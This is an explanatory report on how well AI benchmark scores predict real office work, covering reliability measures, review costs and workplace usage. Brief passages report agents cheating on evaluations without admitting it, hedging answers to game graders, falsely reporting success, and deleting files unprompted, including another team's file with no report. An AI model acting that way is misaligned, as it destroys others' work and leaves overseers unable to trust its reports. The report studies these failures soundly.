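AI models don't have the same background as people, so a model can show a mix of skill and error that would be surprising in a person. It can write a competent legal memo and then treat a fault in its own set-up as a discovery, as Astra did at Epoch AI.

Ethan Mollick, a management professor who studies AI at work, calls this unevenness "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. He still sees important areas in many tasks where it falls well behind people. He says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Presumably it is also harder to write test items for them. His definition also leaves out interaction with other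 people, and he notes that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

Some benchmark results support this view. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored very differently on APEX-Agents and on GDPx's finance and legal tasks, although part of that gap comes from GDPx's choice of difficult tasks. The tax question about Anna's condo is a smaller example. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index in October, yet one family of models found the deadline five times out of five and the other never did. One tax question can't establish much, since two equally good accountants could also answer it differently.

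However, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were among the strongest models on general benchmarks in October, also led on Epoch AI's own work, while the open-weight models trailed. AI models do seem to have general ability, in that better ones tend to be better at many things. Ability also varies far more among models than among applicants for one job, which should make models easier to rank. For example, a model from 2024 and one from late 2026 differ much more than two experienced clerks do.

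So a benchmark may rank AI systems at least as well as a work sample ranks people, but it's harder to infer from a system's score whether it can do the job. When a clerk passes the invoice test, her employer concludes that she can probably do the job, which assumes many abilities the test didn't measure. When a model passes the same test, someone has to check those abilities separately. Hua and colleagues draw on the psychologist Samuel Messick's idea that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A century of evidence from human test-takers therefore can't establish what a model's score means.

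The OECD ran into a version of this problem when it had experts rate AI on practical tests used to certify workers in various occupations. Kalamova explains that such tests are attractive because they involve typical tasks from the job instead of abstract abilities. But people who write certification tests can assume that a human will take them, and the experts found the task descriptions ambiguous and had difficulty comparing AI skills with human ones.

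### Can a simulated workday fill the gap?

Benchmark designers can try to test more of a job by simulating an entire working day, as ORGWorld does. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes 56 simulated companies, each with nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Over a simulated nine-hour day, the agent answers routine requests according to the company's procedures and works on projects that involve several departments. New tasks and events can arrive while earlier duties still need attention.

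This restores several things that GDPval leaves out. The agent has to use several systems, consult colleagues, and keep track of what needs doing without constant direction. A program then checks the result, and the day counts as a success only if the agent has completed every required duty and done nothing prohibited.

Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the 56 days (69.6 percent), and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 31 (55.4 percent). Of the 18 models tested, 13 completed fewer than 20 percent. With only 56 days, some of Fable's lead over Gemini could be luck, but the gap between these two and most of the other models is too large for luck to explain.

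An all-or-nothing rule exaggerates such gaps, as it does for invoices with many fields. If each day had ten duties and failures were independent, an agent that handled 96.4 percent of duties correctly would complete about 70 percent of its days, and one that handled 85 percent correctly would complete about 20 percent. Many of the weaker models may therefore have handled most of their duties correctly.

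Interpreting the 69.6 percent also requires a human score for comparison, which EconoTimes doesn't give. Experienced clerks forget things too, and anybody would find a first day at an unfamiliar company with 29 handbook documents hard. If people completed 95 percent of the days, Fable 5.2 would be far from replacing them, but if they completed 70 percent, it would be about level with them.

Fable 5.2 is also one of the models that failed to meet Epoch AI's employee standard in November. The two results are compatible because the tests cover different parts of a job. ORGWorld's program checks whether the agent completed its duties and followed the rules, which suits work with definite outcomes. Epoch AI's rubrics cover charts and research plans, where an agent can follow every instruction and still produce something a manager sends back. Simulated days seem to have narrowed the gap for procedural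 office work, which makes up much of a clerk's job, but to have changed it little for work that requires judgement.

*AutoBuddy* (2026) tests whether an agent can find the work that needs doing, which earlier simulations handled poorly. Its generator builds a simulated organisation, creates events in it, and calculates the right outcome from the rule that applies. The agent sees the evidence and requests from colleagues, but not that outcome. In one example, three training runs finish at an AI lab where staff may compare runs only if they used the same training data. An agent would break this rule if it did the job that looked obvious and compared all three.

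Most simulated companies also have no history. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that TheAgentCompany and EnterpriseOps-Gym create or reset the environment for each task and include only the systems and data that the tasks need. They have no record of past operations, and they don't reflect how much employees differ in what they can see. APEX-Agents comes closer because its experts build a project first and write several tasks from it, but every task draws on the same material, with no dates and no separate views for different employees. WorkWorlds builds the company before the tasks and keeps dated versions of it. This history matters to a clerk because checking what was done last time is often the quickest way to settle an unclear case.

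The colleagues are the least convincing part of a simulated workplace. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, those in ORGWorld follow prewritten scripts. Scripts make the test fair, since every agent meets the same people. In other benchmarks, a language model plays the colleagues. One of these, TeachArena, checks the replies and regenerates any that fail. *CoworkerBench* compares the controls that designers use, such as what a simulated person can see and when that person acts, but cautions that the comparison doesn't measure how realistic these people are. A real warehouse manager might misremember a delivery, answer the wrong question, or ignore a message for days. An agent that gets prompt, accurate replies in the simulation has had little practice with these problems.

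Tacit knowledge is even harder to simulate, because a simulated company contains only what its designers thought to put there. They can test whether an agent works out from three years of old orders that the customer writes "boxes" to mean pallets, but only if they already know about the habit. Much of what makes an experienced clerk useful is knowledge that her manager couldn't list.

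## How reliable must an agent be to work without checking?

An employer who wants to stop checking an agent's work needs to know more than its average score. Suppose two agents each get 90 percent of an accounts department's tasks right. One fails on every foreign-currency invoice and nothing else, so a clerk can take over those invoices and leave the rest unchecked. The other fails on a random tenth of the tasks, so someone has to check them all. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two agents.

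Running each task several times gives a better picture. Researchers report the results in two ways:

- **pass@k** is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts.
- **pass^k** is the share of tasks on which it succeeds in all k attempts.

Pass@k is useful when someone can look at several results and pick the right one. If nobody is checking, pass^k is the better guide.

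If every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and errors are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is only 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent.

### Why errors repeat

Errors on the same task are usually not independent. If a model misunderstands a rule about tax credits, it will probably misunderstand it again on the next attempt, while an easy task may never cause trouble. The table shows three agents that all average 90 percent:

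| How the agent's failures are spread | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task has a 90% chance of success | 100% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 100% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% | 90% |

When some tasks are harder than others, pass^8 is higher than the simple formula predicts, because the agent can repeat its successes on the easy ones. For an agent that averages 90 percent, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43 to 90 percent.

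Pass^k measures repeated attempts at one task, but a clerk's day consists of many different tasks. If an employer gives any of these three agents eight different tasks chosen at random, the chance that it completes all eight correctly is about 43 percent. An agent with a high pass^8 may therefore still make errors during the day, but its failures are concentrated in certain tasks, which helps if the employer can identify those tasks.

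The measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service. Agents had to talk to customers played by a language model, follow a company's policies and update its records. The test graded them by checking the final state of those records. GPT-4o completed less than half of the tasks. In the retail section, the agents' pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was below 25 percent.

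Later versions keep the method but vary the customers and the kind of business. *CAST* (2026) describes one extension, τ-trait, that gives the simulated customers different personas and adds telecoms and telehealth. The newest is a Japanese version from October 2026. In telecoms tasks the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk them through fixing a phone.

*J-tau* (2026), which introduces the Japanese version, criticises the original because some tasks are still impossible or have no fixed correct result, and because its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. Faulty tasks distort pass^k more than an average. If the answer key for a task were effectively a coin toss, a perfect agent would pass half of its attempts but would pass all eight in only one of every 256 sets of eight.

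### Eight attempts at professional work

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, ran eight agents eight times on each of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. These are the results for the five agents with the highest pass^8, from January 2026. The last column is the difference between the two before it:

| Model | Average per attempt | At least once in eight | All eight | Sometimes |
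| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 30.8% |

The errors were far from independent. If every task had been equally hard for Gemini 3 Flash, it would have solved 89 percent of tasks at least once in eight attempts and about 0.001 percent all eight times. Instead, it never solved 63 percent of the tasks, and it solved only a little over a third of the rest every time. The tasks it solved only sometimes are a problem for an employer, because one successful trial would make them look safe to hand over.

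Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same average score, but Opus got about 42 tasks right in all eight attempts, while Gemini did so on about 31. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that agents differ little in consistency, which seems fair for a gap of this size.

Newer models are much better. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra had the highest score over four attempts, succeeding in all four on 56.3 percent of tasks. This isn't directly comparable with the January figures, because four successes are easier to achieve than eight and Mercor had rewritten the tasks. Mercor has since listed Gemini 4 Argon with an average of 82.4 percent per attempt. By the reasoning above, it should succeed in all four attempts on between 46 and 82 percent of tasks.

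Results varied between runs partly because models didn't always look for the information they needed. A model would search the project's messages in one attempt and find which convention to use, but not search at all in another.

Errors cluster in the same way in personal errands on ShellBench. In the December 2026 results from Koc and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 percent of single attempts. It passed all three attempts on 48.8 percent of tasks, twice the 24.4 percent expected if tasks were equally hard and errors were independent.

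Consistency was much lower on the accounting test, which is the closest of these tests to clerical work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models eight times on each of 160 tasks, 26 of which were data entry. In July, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria but completed only 9.5 percent of tasks in full on an average attempt. No model completed more than 2.6 percent of tasks, or about four, in all eight attempts. On 58 percent of tasks, no model produced a fully correct result in any attempt.

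These figures understate how well the models would do on ordinary bookkeeping. Models scored so well on the original pool of 599 tasks that the designers kept only the hardest simulated companies. A data entry task also has 16 criteria on average, and an attempt fails if it misses any of them.

Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in reliability across 15 models released over 24 months, although accuracy rose. This doesn't contradict the large rise on APEX-Agents, because they define consistency separately from ability:

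consistency on a task = (2 × success rate − 1)²

A measure of consistency alone gives 0 to an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 to an agent that either always succeeds or always fails. Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, rises as the agent becomes more capable, even if it remains erratic on harder tasks. Pass^k is the more practical measure because an employer needs both ability and consistency.

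### How bad are the failures?

An agent that leaves out a chart once a week is very different from one that insults a customer once a week. Experts rated about 29 percent of GPT-5's losing GDPval deliverables as bad or worse (see section 5). Patwardhan and colleagues report that about 3 percent of the losing deliverables were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

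GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61 percent. Catastrophic losses therefore made up at most about 1.8 percent of all its deliverables, or one in 55. That risk is small for a single report, but at that rate an office that produces hundreds a month would have several catastrophic failures. The experts didn't rate the winning deliverables, so the true rate of catastrophic failures could be higher.

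These ratings are from 2025, and newer models may fail less badly. A more recent attempt to measure severity puts a price on each error. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generate a year of accounts for fictional Brazilian companies, plant errors in them and have AI agents audit the books. They calculate an agent's cost as:

cost = expected fines for missed errors + R$250 × number of false alarms

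For an improperly claimed tax credit, the expected fine is 1.75 times the amount claimed, multiplied by the chance of a tax audit. If that chance is 15 percent, missing an error of R$40,000 costs an expected R$10,500, the same as 42 false alarms. Missing an error of R$400 costs an expected R$105, less than one false alarm. A pass-or-fail score would count both misses equally.

On 60 fictional companies, adding an agent to a strong set of fixed rules produced 9 more correct findings and 123 more false alarms. The combination was more expensive than the rules alone for 45 companies, cheaper for 9, and the same for 6. Its average cost was slightly lower because a few of the extra findings were valuable, but the difference could have been chance. The same model did better when it only transcribed the scanned pages and left the checking to the rules, beating the combination for 54 companies and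 never doing worse.

Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory, and the companies are synthetic. Still, the comparison suggests that an office may get more reliable work by giving the agent a smaller part of the job.

Some serious errors are too rare to affect an average. In the January test of APEX-Agents, agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, although no task asked for this. GPT-5.2 was responsible for 21 of these runs, about one in 183 of its total. An office that gave it 200 tasks a day could expect it to delete files about once a day. Rabanser and colleagues exclude their safety measure from their overall reliability score because an agent can behave well 99 percent of the time and cause a disaster in the remaining 1 percent.

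### Work that only looks finished

Some failures are dangerous because the agent's output presents them as successes. In GDPval, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often produced a message promising a file but not the file itself. Requested deliverables were missing from 7.8 percent of Gemini's samples and 6.0 percent of Grok's, compared with 1.4 percent of GPT-5's. A missing file is easier to notice than a false report about a batch of emails, like those from the AutomationBench models in section 4, which usually reported success when they had failed.

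Agents can also raise their scores by hedging. Bennett and colleagues found that some models gave several answers to APEX-Agents questions that had only one correct answer, and the grader gave credit if any of the answers was right. In office work, a clerk who reported two different totals would not have finished the reconciliation. After Mercor changed the grading to reject such answers, some older models' scores fell by more than 20 percent, while most of the newest models' scores did not fall.

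An agent can do what the user asked and still cause harm. On ShellBench, 11.2 percent of the attempts that met every correctness criterion failed a safety criterion, such as keeping private information out of an email. The share is uncertain, because human annotators upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked. Koc and colleagues didn't measure how much harm the failures would have done.

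Agents can also cheat to produce a result that looks finished. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop, the models also failed to acknowledge it. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the share of runs with cheating at 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

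Gemini 3.8 Flash also had the best score on Salesforce's customer-record benchmark in section 4, so a model can score well on completing tasks and still tend to cheat. Faisal describes an agent in Gray Swan's test that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

### A mistyped address and a wrong payment

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether people will notice its errors, whether they can undo them, and how much harm the errors do. A score for field accuracy counts a mistyped postcode and a mistyped bank account number as one error each. But a letter with the wrong postcode usually comes back, and a clerk can correct the record in a few minutes. A payment to the wrong account may go unnoticed until the supplier complains, and by then the money may be impossible to recover.

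An employer can estimate how many errors to accept:

acceptable error rate = acceptable loss per record ÷ average cost of an error

Suppose a company will accept an average loss of 5 cents per record. If a wrong address costs $10 to fix, the company can accept one error in 200, so the agent must get 99.5 percent of addresses right. If a wrong payment costs an average of $1,000 after the bank has recovered what it can, the company can accept only one error in 20,000, so the agent must get 99.995 percent of payments right.

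However, the type of record alone doesn't determine how reliable an agent must be. An address error can send someone's medical results to a stranger, which nobody can undo. A company can make payment errors easier to reverse by holding each payment overnight and asking the supplier to confirm any new bank details. This reduces the number of mistakes that cost $1,000, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes overall.

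An agent whose confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong also needs less supervision, because it can pass the doubtful cases to a person. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by comparing an agent's confidence on tasks it got right with its confidence on those it got wrong. If the two are about the same, the agent's confidence does not help a person decide what to check.

It is much harder to show that an agent is reliable enough for payments than for addresses. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes fewer than one error per 200 addresses, an employer would need about 600 records in a row without an error. To be equally confident that it makes fewer than one error per 20,000 payments, the employer would need about 60,000. APEX-Agents recorded 3,840 runs per model in January, on only 480 different tasks, so even a perfect score couldn't have shown that an agent was safe to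 make payments unchecked.

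## When does a passed task save time or money?

In 2025, GPT-5 finished GDPval's public tasks about 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply than the experts had. These ratios cover only the time and cost of producing a deliverable, not the time a person spends reviewing it and redoing it if it isn't good enough. When Patwardhan and colleagues included that person's time, most of the gain disappeared.

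### The cost of reviewing and redoing

In their simplest scenario with review, an expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

On average, a task took 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39 percent of the time, so the expected time is:

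4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times faster than doing everything by hand. In dollars, the work costs $361, the review $86 and the model about 76 cents, so the same calculation gives $307, or 1.18 times cheaper. GPT-4o succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time and made the work slower, because the expert usually reviewed a draft and then did the task anyway.

The model starts to save time when its success rate is higher than this:

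break-even success rate = (model time + review time) ÷ time by hand

For GPT-5 that is 113.5 ÷ 404, or about 28 percent. The table extends the calculation to other success rates:

| Success rate | Expected time | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28% | 404 minutes | 1.00 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| 60% | 275 minutes | 1.47 |
| 74% | 219 minutes | 1.85 |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.56 |

Only the GPT-5 row is a published result. The other rows are illustrations that reuse the 2025 review and model times, though newer models may take longer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking is more than 11 times as fast as experts, which could mean up to 37 minutes per task. The wait matters little if the expert does something else in the meantime.

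The last row shows that even with a model that never failed, this way of working would be less than four times faster, because the expert still reviews every deliverable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, which described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports a similar gap for auditing. Agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes on work that would take auditors an estimated 2 to 12 hours, but the estimates exclude senior review and corrections.

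### What counts as a success?

GPT-5's 39 percent almost certainly includes ties, although the definition that Patwardhan and colleagues give (see section 6) excludes them. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 won 35.5 percent of its comparisons outright and won or tied 38.8 percent. Counting only wins lowers the speed-up to 1.08. If the 39 percent does include ties, the two figures in the rise from 39 to 74 percent in section 6 were probably calculated the same way.

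Many losing deliverables are still usable (see section 5), so neither figure is quite what an employer needs. If an employer rejected only the 29 percent of GPT-5's losses that experts rated bad or catastrophic, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82 percent and the speed-up about 2.2. With the same model, tasks and review time, the speed-up can therefore range from 1.08 to 2.2, depending on the employer's standard.

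### Other assumptions in the formula

The formula assumes that failed work is worthless and the expert must start again from nothing, but a failed draft often needs only a new paragraph or a corrected total. Lijo varies the work needed to fix a failed draft from none to a full redo, which gives GPT-5 a speed-up of between 1.12 and 3.56.

In data entry, fixing a mistake is usually quick, but checking is slow compared with doing the work. Suppose a keyer needs five minutes to enter an invoice and three minutes to check one that an agent has entered. Even if the agent made no mistakes, checking every invoice would limit the speedup to about 1.7 times. Raising the agent's success rate from 95 to 99 percent therefore saves very little time here unless it lets the keyer stop checking every invoice.

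The review time of 109 minutes is based on experts grading a task for the first time, so it includes reading the request and the files, which a manager who assigned the task would already know. But the graders only had to decide which deliverable was better, and finding every error in one could take longer.

Calculating the speed-up from averages can overstate it, because models fail more often on GDPval's longer tasks (Section 6), which take the most time to redo. Suppose two tasks take 100 and 708 minutes by hand, and a model's success rates on them are 50 and 28 percent. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39 percent, but the speed-up is 1.03, not the 1.12 calculated from the averages.

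The speed-up calculation assumes that human work needs no review, but in many offices a supervisor checks what employees produce. If that check added 109 minutes, including when work is redone by hand, GPT-5's speed-up would rise to 1.20. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out both this review and the possibility that the human's work is also unsatisfactory.

The formula adds no extra cost for disastrous errors. It estimates a saving of about $54 per task, which would disappear if one deliverable in a hundred got past the reviewer with an error that cost $5,400 to fix.

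Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking the model for new drafts until one is good enough. Their formula gives a speed-up of 1.39 for GPT-5, but it assumes that every new draft has the same 39 percent chance of success. Because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same task (see section 8), the expert could keep reviewing drafts of something the model can't do. The researchers think the formula is too pessimistic, since experts would improve their prompts and get faster at reviewing. Better prompts would help if the model had misunderstood the request, but not if it couldn't read a scanned document.

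### How well do people check AI work?

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that reviewers catch every failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged finished answers from a web-browsing agent. Each answer came with one of three kinds of summary of the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers only 39 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the summary, and spent about five to nine minutes on each.

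In an earlier round, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

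People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another group of 12 found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate and were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

These studies are small, and each summary came with different questions, so they can't show which summary is best. A larger experiment had similar results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed five AI drafts, three of which contained a planted error. Their judgements were generally less accurate on the drafts with errors. People asked to identify the AI's assumptions missed errors least often, but the difference between them and people given no prompt wasn't statistically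 significant.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many said they check what AI tells them, but the survey doesn't show how often they find the mistakes.

Missed errors make AI look faster, because nobody spends time fixing them. The next table puts the detection rates from the web-browsing study into GDPval's formula for GPT-5:

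| Failures caught | Speed-up | Deliverables that fail unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.12 | 0% |
| 65% | 1.48 | 21% |
| 39% | 1.93 | 37% |

This is only an illustration, since professionals reviewing work in their own field might do much better, and many outputs that fail on GDPval are merely weaker than the expert's version. But a company that measured only working hours would conclude that its least careful reviewers benefited most from AI.

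Lijo therefore proposes reporting the time saved together with the cost of an error at which the saving disappears:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60 percent of the time. On average, they saved 11.5 minutes and made 0.245 more errors per task, so using AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. These figures come from a deliberately bad case and a model that is now old, but any office that records both time and errors can do the same calculation.

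### Checking less as models improve

If reviews take as long as they did in 2025, the speedup can exceed the 3.56-fold limit only if experts leave some deliverables unreviewed. If a model succeeded 98 percent of the time and an expert reviewed one deliverable in ten, the work would go about 25 times faster, but 1.8 percent of the deliverables would go out with unnoticed failures. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how much those failures cost.

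People may also check less without deciding to. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research showing that people get worse over time at monitoring systems that rarely fail. A reviewer who has passed 200 correct invoices in a row may not look closely at the next one. Improving the model could therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

Lijo used an AI reviewer to test what happens when a reviewer trusts a model too much. It could look up nine figures in each financial brief, and 30 percent of the briefs contained a wrong one. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3 percent, it looked up about seven fewer figures on average and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. Warning it to treat the claimed rate as unverified didn't solve the problem. The experiment can't show how people would behave,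 but many companies already use AI to check AI and have to give it some guidance on how much to check.

AI review can still be useful. In *FinancialAuditBench*, all ten models improved average scores when they reviewed and corrected audit papers, though some papers got worse.

Offices can also have people check the entries most likely to be wrong. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system for extracting data from clinical trials that uses disagreements between AI agents to decide which table cells a person should review. Reviewing 15.6 percent of the cells this way raised accuracy from 91.7 to 95.2 percent, while reviewing the same number at random raised it only to 93.0 percent. An accounts department could do the same with invoices, but it would have to accept the remaining errors, which affected 4.8 percent of cells in the clinical data.

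### From one task to a whole job

A faster task speeds up a job only in proportion to the time it takes. Suppose a clerk spends four hours a day on records that an agent can help with and four hours on phone calls, exceptions and questions from colleagues:

| Speed-up on records | Hours for the day's work | Speed-up for the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.12 | 7.6 | 1.06 |
| 1.85 | 6.2 | 1.30 |
| 3.56 | 5.1 | 1.56 |
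| Records take no time | 4.0 | 2.00 |

Even a perfect agent that needs no checking can at most double the clerk's output. Saving time also doesn't always save money. At a speed-up of 1.30, an office with ten such clerks could do the same work with eight, but an office with one clerk would pay the same salary and gain nearly two spare hours a day.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. He describes the tasks that people still have to do as "weak links" that hold back growth until machines can do the vast majority of them.

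The remaining tasks can limit quality as well as time. Section 1 mentioned "O-ring" jobs, in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer introduced the idea in 1993 and named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to AI. In their model, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply:

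output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n

Suppose processing an invoice takes four steps, and a clerk gets each one right 99 percent of the time. About 96 percent of invoices then come out right. If an agent takes over one step and gets it right 90 percent of the time, the figure drops to about 87 percent.

The model also shows how automating a task can benefit the worker, as Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* When a machine takes over one of four tasks, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, the combined quality of those three tasks rises to about 2.4 times its earlier level (4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3). Total output can then rise even if the machine does its task less than half as well as the worker did, and wages may rise too.

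This "focus effect" seems plausible for a consultant, who can always improve a proposal with more time, but less so for routine clerical work, where a correct record can't be improved. In the invoice example, even if the clerk used the extra time to make the other three steps perfect, only 90 percent of invoices would be correct, compared with 96 percent before.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. Imas adds that the number of tasks matters, because an employer who automates one task out of twenty still needs the worker, while automating the last remaining task saves the whole salary. Employers therefore have more reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks. This is a risk for data entry keyers, who spend 94 percent of their time on tasks that AI could speed up, according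 to the estimates in section 3.

### Redesigning the job

All these models take the list of tasks as given. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this objection to the growth model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). A company might be able to remove a bottleneck instead of automating it. For example, if suppliers sent invoices as structured data, nobody would have to read scans.

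Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this idea to a single firm in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a person has to check an AI step only if its result goes back to a person rather than straight into another AI step. A firm can therefore chain several steps together and check only the final result. In their example, a data scientist asks an AI to find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then checks only the report.

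The example below applies GDPval's formula to a chain of three steps that each take an hour by hand. A check takes 15 minutes, whether it covers one step or the whole chain. If the chain fails, the worker redoes all three steps. The example assumes that errors are independent and that the AI's own time is negligible.

| Success rate per step | Checking every step | One check at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
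| 80% | 81 minutes | 103 minutes |
| 90% | 63 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 95% | 54 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 99% | 47 minutes | 20 minutes |

Below about 90 percent, the firm does better to check every step. Above that, it saves time by checking only once, and further improvements in the AI save much more time than they did below it. Demirer and colleagues argue that this is why better AI may do little for productivity at first and then lead firms to reorganise quite suddenly. A firm can also benefit from giving the AI a step that a person would do better, because giving that step to a person would break the chain and require another check.

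The researchers compared their predictions with data on AI use and the order of steps in documented business processes. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. A step was also more likely to involve AI when the steps around it did, even when the researchers compared similar steps from different processes. This fits the theory, but neighbouring steps could also share software or data that makes AI easier to use. The data also don't show how much time anyone saved.

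The argument depends on the final check catching mistakes from earlier steps without taking longer. That is reasonable when an early mistake leaves visible signs, such as a total that doesn't add up, but much less so for the duplicate invoice in section 4. A manager who sees only the final payment list would find a real supplier, a correct amount and a valid purchase order. She would have to go back to the records to discover that the company had already entered the same invoice, which is the work the chain was supposed to save.

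## Do higher scores show up in workplaces?

A useful benchmark should predict something outside itself, which section 1 called criterion validity. The most direct evidence for GDPval comes from OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), which examined whether business customers turned to OpenAI's best models more in the kinds of work where the models had improved most on the benchmark. Mokski and Sarkar report a modest positive correlation of 0.34, based on only 19 departments.

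### Nineteen departments

Mokski and Sarkar studied users of ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's subscriptions for companies, around the releases of GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. For each department, they compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval with how fast the share of use going to frontier models (OpenAI's large reasoning models) had grown relative to its starting level. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes the comparison.

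Comparing departments was a sensible choice because use was rising everywhere. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, so the frontier models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. Benchmark scores and many other things rose over the same months, so scores and use would have correlated strongly over time whether or not one affected the other.

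Squaring the correlation of 0.34 gives 0.12, which means that differences in benchmark gains account for about an eighth of the variation in usage growth between departments. The rest could come from price, habit, company rules or how well a model connects to a department's software. Mokski and Sarkar also note that benchmark gains explain only some of the shifts in usage.

The figure is also very uncertain. A standard way to find the range around a correlation r from n points is to convert it to another scale:

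z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

The correlation between benchmark gains and usage growth across the 19 departments was 0.34, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of −0.14 to 0.69 (using Fisher's z-transformation). If the two were unrelated, a sample of 19 departments would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 15 percent of the time. OpenAI would have needed about 34 departments for the same correlation to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

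The true correlation could be higher than 0.34, because errors in measuring either variable tend to push a correlation towards zero. GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, so it gives only a rough estimate of a model's gain in any one occupation. If half the variation in measured gains were noise, a true correlation of 0.48 would appear as 0.34.

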